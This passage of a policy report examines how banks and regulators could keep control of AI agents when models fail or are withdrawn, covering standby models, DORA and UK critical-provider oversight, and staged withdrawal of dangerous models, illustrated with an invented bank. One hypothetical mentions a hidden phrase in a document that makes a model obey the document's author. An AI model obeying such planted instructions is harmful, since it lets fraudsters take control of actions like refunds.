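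Two developers' services could plausibly fail together if they share infrastructure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's own AI services. A bad setting in one developer's model, by contrast, would normally affect only that developer. One day's overlap isn't enough to tell whether a fifth is the right share, but the invented bank would be unwise to plan on 13 minutes.

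The calculation also assumes an instant switch. Suppose the first service's 43.8 hours of downtime consist of 40 equal outages of about 66 minutes. With the 55-minute switch-over described earlier, the agent would still be down for about 37 hours a year, even if the second service never failed. With a one-minute switch, it would be down for 40 minutes a year. A standby that takes an hour to start is therefore nearly useless against ordinary outages, though it would be very useful if a developer withdrew the model for 19 days.

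### Five kinds of standby

The times below are estimates for the invented bank.

| Standby | Time to take over | Main cost | What it protects against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live second model | Seconds to minutes | Continuous testing of two models | Short outages and withdrawal of one model | A cause that affects both |
| Tested standby | About an hour | Repeated testing | Long outages and sudden withdrawal | Tests go out of date |
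| Untested alternative | Weeks to three months | Little until the bank needs it | Retirement with long notice | Too slow for a sudden withdrawal |
| Self-hosted open model | About an hour if the machines are ready | Machines and specialists | Withdrawal by any developer; outages at model services | The bank's own failures |
| Return to staff | A day for urgent cases | Wages and practice | Any failure of the models, including shared mistakes | Staff can handle only a fifth of disputes |

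A live second model handles some disputes every day, so the bank sees that model's mistakes in normal conditions. The bank pays to process each dispute only once, whichever model handles it, so the extra cost is mostly testing. But an automatic switch removes the pause in which staff could check whether the second model shares the first one's faults.

For refund disputes, a tested standby looks like the best value because customers can usually wait an hour, and the bank's plan allows a day for urgent cases. An agent that checks card payments for fraud while customers stand at the till would need the live second model.

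### How far open models trail

The UK's AI Security Institute lists protection from a supplier's shutdown as a benefit of open models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But Patience points out that users must then handle security, infrastructure and upkeep themselves, which many companies can't easily do.

Switching to an open model now causes a fairly small loss of quality on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each leading open model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading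 closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A bank that ruled out Chinese models would therefore be about six months behind closed models instead of three.

How far open models lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in general abilities had averaged four months since January. In its test of working out furniture assembly from photographs, published in September, open models were about seven months behind.

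These lags don't measure how many refunds an open model would decide wrongly. A bank whose agent worked well three months ago on the best closed model then available might lose little by switching to an open model of similar ability. Verint's main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was an open model. The bank can check how much it would lose by testing the model on its own past disputes, which it has to do for any substitute anyway.

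### Testing the substitute again

A test result applies only to the model and instructions tested, and either can change. If the invented bank edits its refund policy five times a year and the substitute model's developer updates it three times, the bank has reason to repeat the test eight times a year. The bank may also have to replace the substitute when the developer retires that model.

Skipping the repeat is easy because nothing visibly breaks. tianpan.co's *The Model-Preference Fork* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes how the team that controls routing may send more work to a cheaper model and assume the instructions will suit it, while the team that wrote the instructions assumes the router will use only tested combinations. Instructions usually do work on another model, which may encourage the routing team's assumption. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts shortened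 for one model generally worked on others, but one written for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five. The invented bank can reduce the risk by having the router reject any combination of model and instructions that isn't on a list of tested ones.

Automatic grading makes repeated tests cheaper, but the grader itself needs checking. Verint used another AI model to judge answers and had three people grade a sample by hand to see how reliable it was. Casey and colleagues estimated that, on the company's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted about 90% of correct answers and about 38% of wrong ones, and they corrected for these errors statistically. If the invented bank used such a grader without correction, a substitute that got 5% of disputes wrong would appear to get about 12% wrong, mostly because the grader would reject correct decisions. The bank might then turn down a good substitute.

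### When the staff have gone

The bank therefore needs people who can settle disputes, both to take over when the models fail and to judge whether a substitute is good enough. But if the agent works well, the bank gradually loses its reason to employ them.

If a quarter of the invented bank's 40 trained staff leave each year and the bank doesn't replace them, about 22 will remain after two years. They could settle roughly 11% of each day's disputes, down from 20%. If 12% of disputes are urgent, they couldn't keep up even with those. The exit plan would still list handing disputes back to staff, and the bank might not notice the problem until it ran the drill.

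Skills can fade even if nobody leaves. Staff who see only the cases the agent hands over will stay good at difficult disputes but may become slow at routine ones, which would make up most of the work in an emergency. They also need a screen for looking up payments and issuing refunds, and the bank may have removed the old one to save money.

Good evidence on how quickly staff can take work back from an AI agent is hard to find. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by an executive at the company Origina, urges firms to work out how they would operate if access changed overnight, but it offers no measurements. The invented bank would have to collect its own evidence. On one day each month, it could give staff a random tenth of disputes, time them and compare their decisions with the agent's. This would add some wage costs, but it would keep staff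 in practice and provide newly decided cases for testing the next substitute model.

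## Direct supervision of critical technology providers

The invented bank can test its substitute model and keep its staff in practice, but it can't inspect a model developer or find out how the developer would handle a sudden shutdown. Financial authorities in the EU and Britain can now do both with some technology companies that many financial firms depend on, and American bank regulators have had a looser version of this power since 1962. In early December 2026, neither the EU's list of these companies nor Britain's included a specialist model developer.

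### How the EU chooses critical providers

The EU agencies for banking (EBA), securities markets (ESMA), and insurance and pensions (EIOPA) jointly choose the critical providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they made their first choices. They collected the registers that financial firms keep under DORA and worked with national supervisors to assess how critical each provider was. They then notified the providers they judged critical and considered their written responses before making a final decision.

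DORA, the European Union regulation behind the regime, requires the agencies to consider how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are to the whole system, and how much those customers rely on it for critical or important functions. They must also consider how easily the provider could be replaced, using much the same criteria as banks use in their registers.

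Reliance through subcontractors counts too, so a model developer could qualify as critical even if no bank had a contract with it. But the agencies learn about this reliance mainly from the registers. The invented bank lists its model developer only because it classes handling refund disputes as important. If many banks classed similar work as unimportant, the developer would look less critical to the agencies than it was.

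A provider has six weeks to respond to the agencies' assessment, and oversight must begin within a month of the final notice. A company that the agencies have not chosen can apply for designation, and the agencies then have six months to decide.

The agencies published their first list, of 19 providers, on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* says the providers include cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology firms. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business are on the list. The data centre and telecommunications companies are Equinix, InterXion, Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange. The other five (Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services) mostly build and run technology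 for other companies.

### What a lead overseer can do

Each critical provider has a lead overseer, which is the one of the three agencies responsible for the largest share of the provider's financial customers, measured by assets. A team that includes staff from national supervisors helps the overseer examine the provider.

The overseer can demand contracts, audit reports, incident reports and information about the provider's subcontractors. It can also enter the provider's premises and summon the provider's representatives to explain the overseer's findings. The overseer examines security, availability, testing and how the provider reports incidents to customers. It also checks how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, which affects their switch-over control.

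The overseer adopts recommendations within three months of finishing an inspection. It might advise the provider to install security patches faster, or to change contract terms that create a single point of failure. It can also advise against using a subcontractor outside the EU for critical or important functions, if the arrangement would pose a clear and serious risk to financial stability or to financial firms. The provider has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer normally has to name the provider publicly and describe the problem.

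A provider that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its remedies faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A hypothetical provider with annual turnover of €36.5 billion would face up to €1 million a day, or about €182 million over six months. That total is about 0.5% of annual turnover, a sixth of the maximum fine under the AI Act for a developer that refuses a Commission request to restrict a model.

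These penalties don't apply to a provider that rejects a recommendation. It would owe nothing for refusing to fix a weakness if it handed over every document and explained why.

### Who holds the stop in the last resort

The lead overseer can't shut down a provider's services, even when the provider leaves a serious risk unaddressed. Further action is up to the authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers, which are national supervisors or, for the largest euro area banks, the ECB. They tell firms about the risks identified in the recommendations, and each firm must take those risks into account. If a firm doesn't deal with them adequately, its supervisor can warn it and then, as a last resort, order it to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the provider has addressed the risks. Where necessary, the supervisor can order the firm to end its contract with the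 provider.

Supervisors have the legal right to order a stop, and the financial firms have to carry it out. The order covers only those firms' use of the service, so a hospital running an agent on the same model could continue as before.

The wording doesn't fit the invented bank well, because the bank has no contract with the model developer. If the developer were a critical provider and the bank were ordered to end contracts with it, the bank would have none to end. An order to suspend use of the developer's service would probably apply to the bank, though DORA doesn't specify how such an order works when the service arrives through two other companies. The bank could comply by blocking the agent's payments and having its software firm move the work to another developer's model.

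The procedure is also slow. The order would come about seven months after the inspection ended if the overseer took its full three months to adopt recommendations, the provider took 60 days to reply, and the supervisor took another 60 days after warning the bank. The supervisor must then give firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. The invented bank needs four months to replace its software firm, so the whole process could take most of a year. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic carried out the US government's order in under five hours.

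That pace may be adequate for dealing with a provider that refuses to fix a long-standing weakness, but it is useless against an agent paying out £2,400 a minute. Supervisors can act more quickly against the bank itself. DORA separately allows them to order a financial firm to stop conduct that breaches the regulation, whether or not its supplier is on the list.

### Britain's critical third parties

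In Britain the Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA supervise them jointly. The Treasury can choose a company only if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* adds that selection usually starts with a recommendation from one of the regulators.

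The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but bind only designated companies. As the first anniversary approached, MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that no company had been designated, despite warnings from lawmakers. The Treasury designated the first four from 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

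Five more firms followed on 17 November: BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that oversight covers only specific systemic services and that the government expects the total to stay small. BlackRock is listed as a supplier of investment management technology. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once, which is the same idea as keeping a second AI model live.

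Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) identifies the detailed rules as the PRA's PS16/24 and the FCA's PS24/16. Under these rules, a designated provider must report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms, in an initial report and then updates. It must have an incident management plan and rehearse it with some of its customers. It must also test whether its systemic services could continue through a severe but plausible disruption. It must prepare for the end of any such service, whatever the cause, with arrangements to transfer the work and return customers' data.

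This last duty supports switch-over control, but only from the provider's side. A designated developer that received an order like the one in June could have returned customers' files and helped them prepare to move. It still couldn't have kept the model available, and customers would have needed another supplier with the capacity to take the work.

The three regulators can set and enforce rules for designated companies, gather information and investigate, according to HM Treasury (2024). They can also direct a company to do something or stop doing it and, as a last resort, bar it from serving financial firms. A British order therefore goes to the provider, whereas an EU order goes to the provider's financial customers. If the Treasury designated a model developer, the regulators could in principle require it to suspend a faulty model for British banks.

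In the EU, critical providers pay fees proportional to their turnover, which cover the lead overseers' full supervision costs. British regulators are still deciding how to recover their own costs and have asked for views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### The American examination power

American regulators can examine a company's work for banks without designating the company first. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 applies when a bank has another company perform certain services, including bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and similar functions. The bank's federal regulator can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must report the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes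 first. In practice, the agencies concentrate on large suppliers that serve many banks and share examination findings with those banks.

If the invented bank were American, settling refund disputes would probably be close enough to bookkeeping for the Act to cover the bank's software firm. An examiner could then ask the firm to show how it would stop the agent. It is less clear that the Act covers the model developer. The Act applies to services a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", which might include work passed down a supply chain. But a developer that sells the same model to thousands of companies could argue that it performs no service for the bank.

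A 2021 rule requires companies covered by the Act to notify their bank customers as soon as possible of a computer-security incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, their services for four hours or more. Retiring a model, or withdrawing it under a government order, might not count as such an incident.

| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the providers | EBA, ESMA and EIOPA | Treasury | No designation needed |
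| Who supervises them | One of the three agencies as lead overseer | Bank of England, PRA and FCA | The bank's federal regulator |
| Designated providers | 19 | 9 | No equivalent list |
| What supervisors can require | Information and access; recommendations are not binding | Compliance with rules and directions | Access to examine the service; compliance with rules |
| Last resort | Supervisors order financial firms to suspend or end their use | Regulators bar the provider from serving financial firms | Regulators act as if the bank did the work itself |
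| Specialist model developers | None | None | Only if they perform a covered service |

### Whether model developers will be next

On 2 December 2026, officials at a conference in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the EU's criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, also said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. The officials gave no timetable and announced no designations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the 19.

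A developer could have commercial reasons to want a supervisor. Banks have to investigate their important suppliers anyway, and a developer that could show it is regularly examined might win cautious banks as customers more easily. If a developer applied under DORA's voluntary procedure in December 2026, the agencies would have to decide by June 2027.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the UK Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year, as Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* and Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* note. The FCA has also raised the possibility of designating AI firms. The July designations met the Committee's request for cloud providers, but the five companies added in November included no model developer. Since the process takes about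 six months, the Treasury will miss the deadline for AI unless it has already started in private.

The lists cover part of the AI market. Google develops Gemini and sells it through Google Cloud, which is on both lists. Under DORA, the agencies consider the services of a whole corporate group when they decide whether a provider is critical, so an overseer examining Google Cloud could reasonably ask about Gemini. Asking about Claude would be harder, because another company develops and controls it, even though banks can buy it through Google Cloud.

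### How a developer can stay out of view

Suppose the cloud provider in the invented bank's chain is Amazon Web Services and the developer is Anthropic. The lead overseer can examine Amazon's data centres, backups and incident plans. But Anthropic may make some of the decisions that most affect the refund agent, such as when to retire a model or whether to suspend a customer.

Amazon had been on the EU list for almost seven months when it removed Fable 5 for all its customers in June at Anthropic's request. Banks would have lost the model that evening even if an inspection that afternoon had found no fault in any Amazon data centre.

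EU overseers can require Amazon to provide information about companies to which it has outsourced work, and they can comment on its plans to subcontract. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), from a think tank on European financial regulation, says that subcontracting will be a key point of attention. But an overseer might learn from Amazon's contracts that Anthropic can withdraw a model at short notice, and still be unable to inspect Anthropic or find out how it makes that decision. A cloud provider might also argue that it only resells the model and that the developer therefore isn't its subcontractor.

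If the software firm bought the model directly from the developer, the bank's chain might contain no designated company. The developer would appear in the registers of banks that used it for important functions, and the agencies could count those entries, but they could not inspect the developer until they had designated it.

Designation would also have limits, because both regimes mainly concern whether a service stays secure and available. DORA also mentions the quality of services, so an overseer might be able to examine how a developer tests a new version before replacing the old one. But a model that was online all day and wrongly approved 5% of refunds could pass most checks under these regimes. The bank would still have to find that fault in its own daily sample of decisions.

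### What EU oversight has produced so far

Regulators spent much of 2025 collecting registers and choosing providers, and Eurofi dates full operation to January 2026, although the EBA titled its conference page *The first two years of DORA Oversight*. That month, the three EU agencies signed a memorandum of understanding with the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA on overseeing critical providers. It provides for coordination and information sharing, which should help with companies on both the EU and UK lists, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

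The clearest result so far is better information about who depends on whom. At a seminar in March 2026, an official said that mapping critical providers had clearly revealed the financial industry's dependence on companies outside the EU. In Eurofi's summary, an unnamed representative of a large American cloud company described designation as "more evolutionary than revolutionary", because the company had prepared for several years. The company's priority for 2026 was to help examiners understand its technology. Another industry speaker said the decisive test of DORA would be a major incident.

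In June 2026 the three agencies published their first annual overview of the major technology incidents that financial firms reported under DORA. Pillsbury (2026) notes that dependence on third parties was behind nearly a third of them. This supports the case for supervising suppliers, but reports from financial firms can't show whether the overseers have made any supplier safer.

There is no public sign yet that an overseer has imposed a daily penalty or that a supervisor has ordered banks to suspend a critical provider's service. DORA requires the overseer to publish penalties except in special circumstances, so the public would probably know about a large one. But recommendations can stay private if the provider accepts them, so outsiders can't tell whether providers are quietly fixing their weaknesses or the overseers have barely started.

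*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers to AI-assisted cyberattacks and to act against large technology companies that are slow to patch their software. The lead overseers can already recommend faster patching, so patching speed is a useful test of whether recommendations work without penalties.

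### Overseers who can only recommend

Under the EU regime, overseers recommend changes and someone else has to make them. One criticism is that this leaves overseers without real power. One reply is that officials shouldn't run a cloud service or a model, because they would know less about it than the provider's engineers, and a mistaken order could disrupt thousands of customers outside finance. DORA tells overseers to minimise the risk of such disruption. Before making recommendations, they must give the provider 30 days to describe the likely effect on those customers.

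Supporters can also argue that the last resort gives a cloud company or developer a good reason to follow a recommendation. Even if nobody can fine it for refusing, it might lose all its EU financial customers.

However, this threat is weakest against the providers that are hardest to replace, and the agencies designate providers partly for that reason. Before ordering a bank to suspend a service, a supervisor has to consider whether doing so would endanger the bank's operations. If the invented bank could handle only a fifth of its disputes without the agent, and hundreds of other banks were in the same position, the supervisor would be reluctant to give the order, and the provider would know about that reluctance.

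As with any withdrawal of a model, the threat becomes more credible as banks get better at switching. British regulators have a stronger power because they can direct the provider. A narrow direction to fix one fault would do less damage than a ban, but a complete ban on serving financial firms would have the same credibility problem.

### American parents

Many of the designated companies have American parents. A critical provider based outside the EU must establish an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms may not use it. The overseer then has a company to deal with in the EU, but the people who run the service may be elsewhere. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the country's authorities don't object. During those inspections it can enter buildings and examine records, but it can't use the powers it has inside the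 EU to seal rooms or summon representatives.

*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the EU's list gives regulators over cloud providers, although it names some EU subsidiaries. The first four companies Britain designated were also European subsidiaries. In November the Treasury designated two American companies directly, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., though enforcing an order against them in the US is harder than issuing it.

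European authorities have some leverage because they can restrict a provider's access to the market. If a provider opposes an inspection, the overseer must warn it that supervisors can make financial firms end their contracts with it. Few large technology companies would risk that to avoid an inspection. DORA also requires the EU agencies to make cooperation arrangements with foreign authorities so that inspections abroad go smoothly.

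None of this would override an order from Washington, because direct supervision can't make an American company break American law. On 12 June, a European subsidiary of Anthropic could have cooperated fully with its overseer and still been unable to offer Fable 5. At the March seminar, a public representative urged Europe to plan for the possibility of the United States using American technology for sanctions or retaliation. Direct supervision could help with that planning by showing which important functions depend on American models.

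### Designation as a seal of approval

Banks may mistake designation for a recommendation. DORA requires a critical provider to notify its financial customers of its designation, and a busy manager could take the notice as good news. RegTech Analyst tells firms that a vendor's designation brings "a degree of reassurance".

The authorities designate the providers whose failure would do the most harm. Designation doesn't mean that a provider has passed a test, and the FCA points out that it isn't the same as authorisation. British rules also forbid a designated company to imply that the regulators have endorsed it, which seems sensible if model developers hope to use designation to attract customers. Still, a company that expects inspectors probably takes more care than an otherwise identical company that doesn't.

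A related fear is that banks will check their suppliers less carefully once a supervisor is checking them too. Financial firms in both the EU and Britain remain legally responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, and Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) warns that designation is no substitute for a firm's own checks. The PRA fined TSB's former technology chief after he relied too heavily on a supplier's letter, and a manager who relied on a designation notice would probably be penalised too.

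There is no good evidence yet on whether designation makes banks careless. It plausibly could, since many British firms already rely on vendor assurances for third-party AI. Some reduction in checking might be reasonable, because once inspectors have examined a data centre's backup power, 200 banks gain little by each examining it again. But inspectors at the cloud provider won't find out whether the invented bank's hourly refund limit works, or whether anyone at the bank knows how to freeze the payment queue.

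## Applying the banking requirements to AI agents

A hospital, an airline or an online shop may run agents on the same models as the invented bank, but it doesn't have to follow the banking rules. Lawmakers could adapt six requirements from banking for deployers and model developers in any industry:

1. The deployer keeps a register of its agents. For each one, it records every important supplier down to the model developer, the exact model and any backup, who can stop the agent, and how long that takes.
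2. The deployer can stop the agent from acting without anyone else's help, and times this at least every three months.
3. For critical uses, the deployer has a substitute that can take over within the longest outage it can tolerate. The substitute may be another developer's model or trained staff. The deployer tests it again whenever the model or its instructions change.
4. A developer gives at least 120 days' notice before it retires a model, and keeps the model running until then. It may withdraw a dangerous model at once, but must explain why and help customers move.
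5. A named person at the deployer answers for the agent, and that person or a deputy can order a stop at any hour.
6. A public authority supervises any developer on which many important services depend. It can inspect the developer, make it rehearse a withdrawal and direct it to fix faults.

The 120 days match the time the invented bank needs to replace its software firm. There is little evidence on how long real deployers take to make such a change, so a real rule might need a different period.

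Banks already keep registers, plan exits and, in Britain, name responsible managers. The requirement for a stop that a deployer can use alone comes from the trading rules. The register would record more than DORA's, which has no field for the exact model or for who can stop it.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a similar framework for financial firms. Firms would map their AI suppliers, sort them by importance and ease of replacement, set limits for AI failures, plan fallbacks and manage their reliance on each provider. Shelby also notes that the teams that check whether a model is fair and accurate rarely share a register with the teams that keep services running. A firm can therefore approve a model as trustworthy without anyone asking what happens if it becomes unavailable.

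### Five ways to lose an agent

The table applies the six requirements to the invented bank, assuming that its suppliers follow them too.

| Case | Requirements that help | Who then holds the control | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent approves false claims | The bank's own stop; the named person | The bank | Refunds paid before anyone notices; promises already sent |
| The developer has an outage | The tested substitute | The bank, or its software firm if that firm routes the disputes | Outages shorter than the switch-over; a failure at a cloud provider that both models use |
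| A government orders a withdrawal | The substitute; the register, which shows which agents use the model | The government and developer control the old model; the bank controls the move | An order that also covers the substitute |
| The developer becomes insolvent | The substitute; supervision, which may give early warning | Whoever manages the insolvency controls the old model; the bank controls the move | Too little capacity at other developers |
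| A faulty update reaches every customer | The bank's own stop; supervision of how the developer releases updates | The bank controls payments; the developer controls the repair | Small errors that look normal; a substitute with the same fault |

The bank's own stop control and the tested substitute provide most of the protection. The notice period helps in none of the five cases, because it covers only planned retirements. Planned retirements are probably more common than government orders or insolvencies, but the bank has time to prepare for them.

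Banking rules have the most to add when an AI developer becomes insolvent. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the world's most important banks to be able to absorb large losses and to fail in an orderly way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that AI companies could also have obligations that grow with their importance to society, so that none becomes too big to fail. For example, a large developer might have to set aside enough money to run its models for 120 days after it failed. If running them cost £10 million a day and customers' payments covered 70% of that, the developer would need a reserve of £360 million. The reserve would give customers time to move to another provider, provided that enough engineers stayed to run the models.

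The faulty update is the hardest case to notice because the model can keep responding on time while its answers get worse, which Shelby calls "silent degradation". A limit set in hours of outage does not cover this, so Shelby would have firms decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure. The invented bank's exit plan, for example, takes effect when more than 3% of decisions in a daily sample are wrong.

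Even so, the trigger could be slow. Suppose an update raises the bank's error rate from 1% to 3%, and staff check 200 of the 5,000 decisions it makes each day. They would find six errors on an average day, but the plan takes effect only at seven. On any given day, the chance of finding seven or more is about 39%. The bank would therefore take about two and a half days on average to react and would make about 250 extra mistakes in that time.

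Ten banks that pooled their samples would notice a rise in errors much sooner. Together they would find about 60 errors in 2,000 decisions instead of the usual 20, a difference far too large to be chance. A supervisor could make developers release each update to a few customers first and collect the results before anyone else receives it. A bank can't arrange this alone, but if the developer sells a dated version of the model that stays the same until the developer retires it, the bank can ask its software firm to use that version.

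Stopping the faulty model could also cause disruption if every bank did it at the same time. In a foreword to *Frontier and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, Bryan Zhang warns that defensive actions that protect one institution can amplify disruption when many take them. Two hundred banks might all switch to the same substitute within an hour. This is one reason the proposed register should name each agent's backup.

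### What does not carry over

Bank supervisors can inspect a bank, fine its managers and, in the worst case, take away its licence. An online shop usually needs no comparable licence, and no inspector will ask to see its register. A shop might follow the six requirements if an insurer or a large customer insisted, but many would face no such pressure. Hospitals and power companies have regulators, but these were not set up to examine AI suppliers.

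The British government has started preparing for incidents outside finance. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident, and on how to identify and report near misses. This work would help the authorities learn from failures, but it doesn't yet require any deployer to have a way to stop its agents.

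Testing a substitute costs about the same however many disputes a firm handles, so small deployers pay more per dispute. If testing costs £20,000 a year, the invented bank, with about 1.8 million disputes a year, would pay roughly a penny for each. A shop with 200 disputes a month would pay more than £8 for each, and might do better to have the owner settle disputes by hand when the agent fails.

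A small shop also can't negotiate with a model developer. The law could put more of the duties on the software firm that sells the agent. That firm can test one substitute for all its customers and include a payment limit in the product. The shop would then only have to set the limit and know how to turn the agent off. The shop would depend on the software firm for its substitute, which is a weaker position than the bank's but better than having no substitute.

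Models also change much faster than the systems for which regulators wrote the exit rules. A firm like Verint, which replaces a retiring model about once a year, could pass an annual test just before the tested model is retired. The third requirement therefore links tests to changes instead of dates. A firm could keep the work manageable by running a short test after every change and a full one only if the short test shows that decisions have changed.

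### When a dangerous model has to go at once

Suppose a developer discovers that a short phrase hidden in a document makes its model obey whoever wrote the document. Fraudsters could use it to obtain refunds, and others could do much worse. The developer would have good reason to withdraw the model that day. But a hospital might be using the model to sort urgent referrals, and patients could be harmed if it stopped without warning.

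*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for ways to limit this kind of disruption. Several methods could help, but none removes the conflict.

A developer could withdraw the model in stages. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which people use agents for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. The developer limits how many requests customers can make each hour, but exempts those it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss moving to another system.

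Whether an exemption is wise depends on the source of the danger. If strangers are misusing the model, a hospital with vetted staff adds little to the danger and can probably keep using it. But if the model itself makes dangerous mistakes or follows hidden instructions, a hospital may be the worst place to leave it running.

In an invented example, 500 firms use a model and need five days to move to another. Twenty of them provide critical services and would each lose £2 million a day without the original model. The other 480 would each lose £50,000 a day. While all 500 use the model, it causes an expected £60 million of harm a day.

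| Decision | Cost of lost service | Expected harm from the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on for five days | £0 | £300 million | £300 million |
| Withdraw it at once | £320 million | £0 | £320 million |
| Exempt the 20 critical firms, if they account for 4% of the harm | £120 million | £12 million | £132 million |
| Exempt the 20 critical firms, if they account for all of the harm | £120 million | £300 million | £420 million |

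The exemption is by far the best decision if the danger is spread evenly across users, and by far the worst if it comes entirely from critical uses. A developer may not know which is true in the first few hours. It would be safer to withdraw the model from everyone by default, and to exempt critical firms only with good evidence that the danger lies elsewhere. (The sums also treat deaths and lost revenue alike, which a real decision could not.)

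The stages can also follow what the model does instead of who uses it. The developer could first stop the model from requesting actions, while still letting it read and write text. The invented bank's agent would keep sorting complaints, and staff would approve each refund. This would limit the harm from a fault that makes agents act wrongly, but it would not stop a model from helping people design weapons.

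The developer could also keep an older, well-tested model as a reserved fallback, with enough capacity for critical customers. Opus 4.8 served as the fallback in June 2026, although Anthropic had presumably not planned for a government order. If critical customers account for 4% of use, reserving capacity for them would cost far less than duplicating the whole service. But an older model from the same developer may have the same fault, and a government order might cover both models, so critical customers would still need a substitute from elsewhere.

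Continuity duties should probably never delay a developer in withdrawing a model for safety reasons. They could apply from the moment the model stops. The developer would then have to tell customers and the supervisor why it withdrew the model, give customers their records and offer any safe fallback it has. The supervisor would review the reasons afterwards, because a developer might otherwise call an unprofitable model dangerous to avoid the notice period.

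Patients could still be harmed in the first hour, before any of this help arrives. The hospital therefore has reason to keep its own substitute, which it would also need if an outage suddenly made the model unavailable. A common rule would also help cautious developers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that withdraws a model for safety reasons may fall behind competitors that don't.

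### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act gives customers in every industry a right to switch between "data processing services", mainly cloud services, so small firms don't have to bargain for it. Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services* reproduces Article 23, which requires providers to remove obstacles to moving to another provider or to the customer's own machines. Where relevant, customers must also be able to use several providers at once, as a bank with a live second model would.

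According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider can't require more than two months' notice of a switch, the switch should normally take no more than 30 days, and the customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that customers on free plans have these rights too. A-Team Insight reports that switching charges are due to end on 12 January 2027. It expects the Act and DORA together to shift attention from contractual promises to what firms can show they can do.

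It is less clear whether the Act covers AI models. The Act applies to services that give customers on-demand access to a shared and adjustable pool of computing resources. The European Commission's guidance excludes a music streaming service because its customers pay for music, not computing. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that a model sold to businesses over the internet and priced by use is hard to exclude, because those customers are in substance buying computing. A consumer chatbot looks more like the streaming service, as does a specialised assistant whose customers pay for finished work and can't adjust the computing behind it.

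On this reading, the invented bank's software firm would have a right to switch away from the cloud provider's model service. The bank might have no similar right against the software firm, because it pays for settled disputes. The bank would have a better claim if it could configure the agent and choose the model. An agent built mostly to one bank's specification might also fall under an exception for custom-built services. This is one lawyer's view, and Gauci notes that the Commission's guidance isn't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the definition differently.

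*The Right to Switch under the EU Data Act*, by the venture capital firm Point Nine, argues against the right because it now lets a customer who agreed to a three-year contract leave on two months' notice, even if both sides freely negotiated the longer term. The objection has some force, because a seller that can't count on three years of payments may charge more or offer less, though investors in software companies have an obvious interest in long contracts.

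The Act's larger limitation for AI agents is that it helps customers leave a supplier that is still working, whereas Fable 5's users lost access to the model. The two months are the maximum notice a customer must give, and the limit doesn't oblige a developer to give any notice before withdrawing a model. The Act also gives customers no right to the model's weights, as Gauci notes. It would make planned moves cheaper, and perhaps encourage more firms to try a second supplier before they need one.

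### General cybersecurity law

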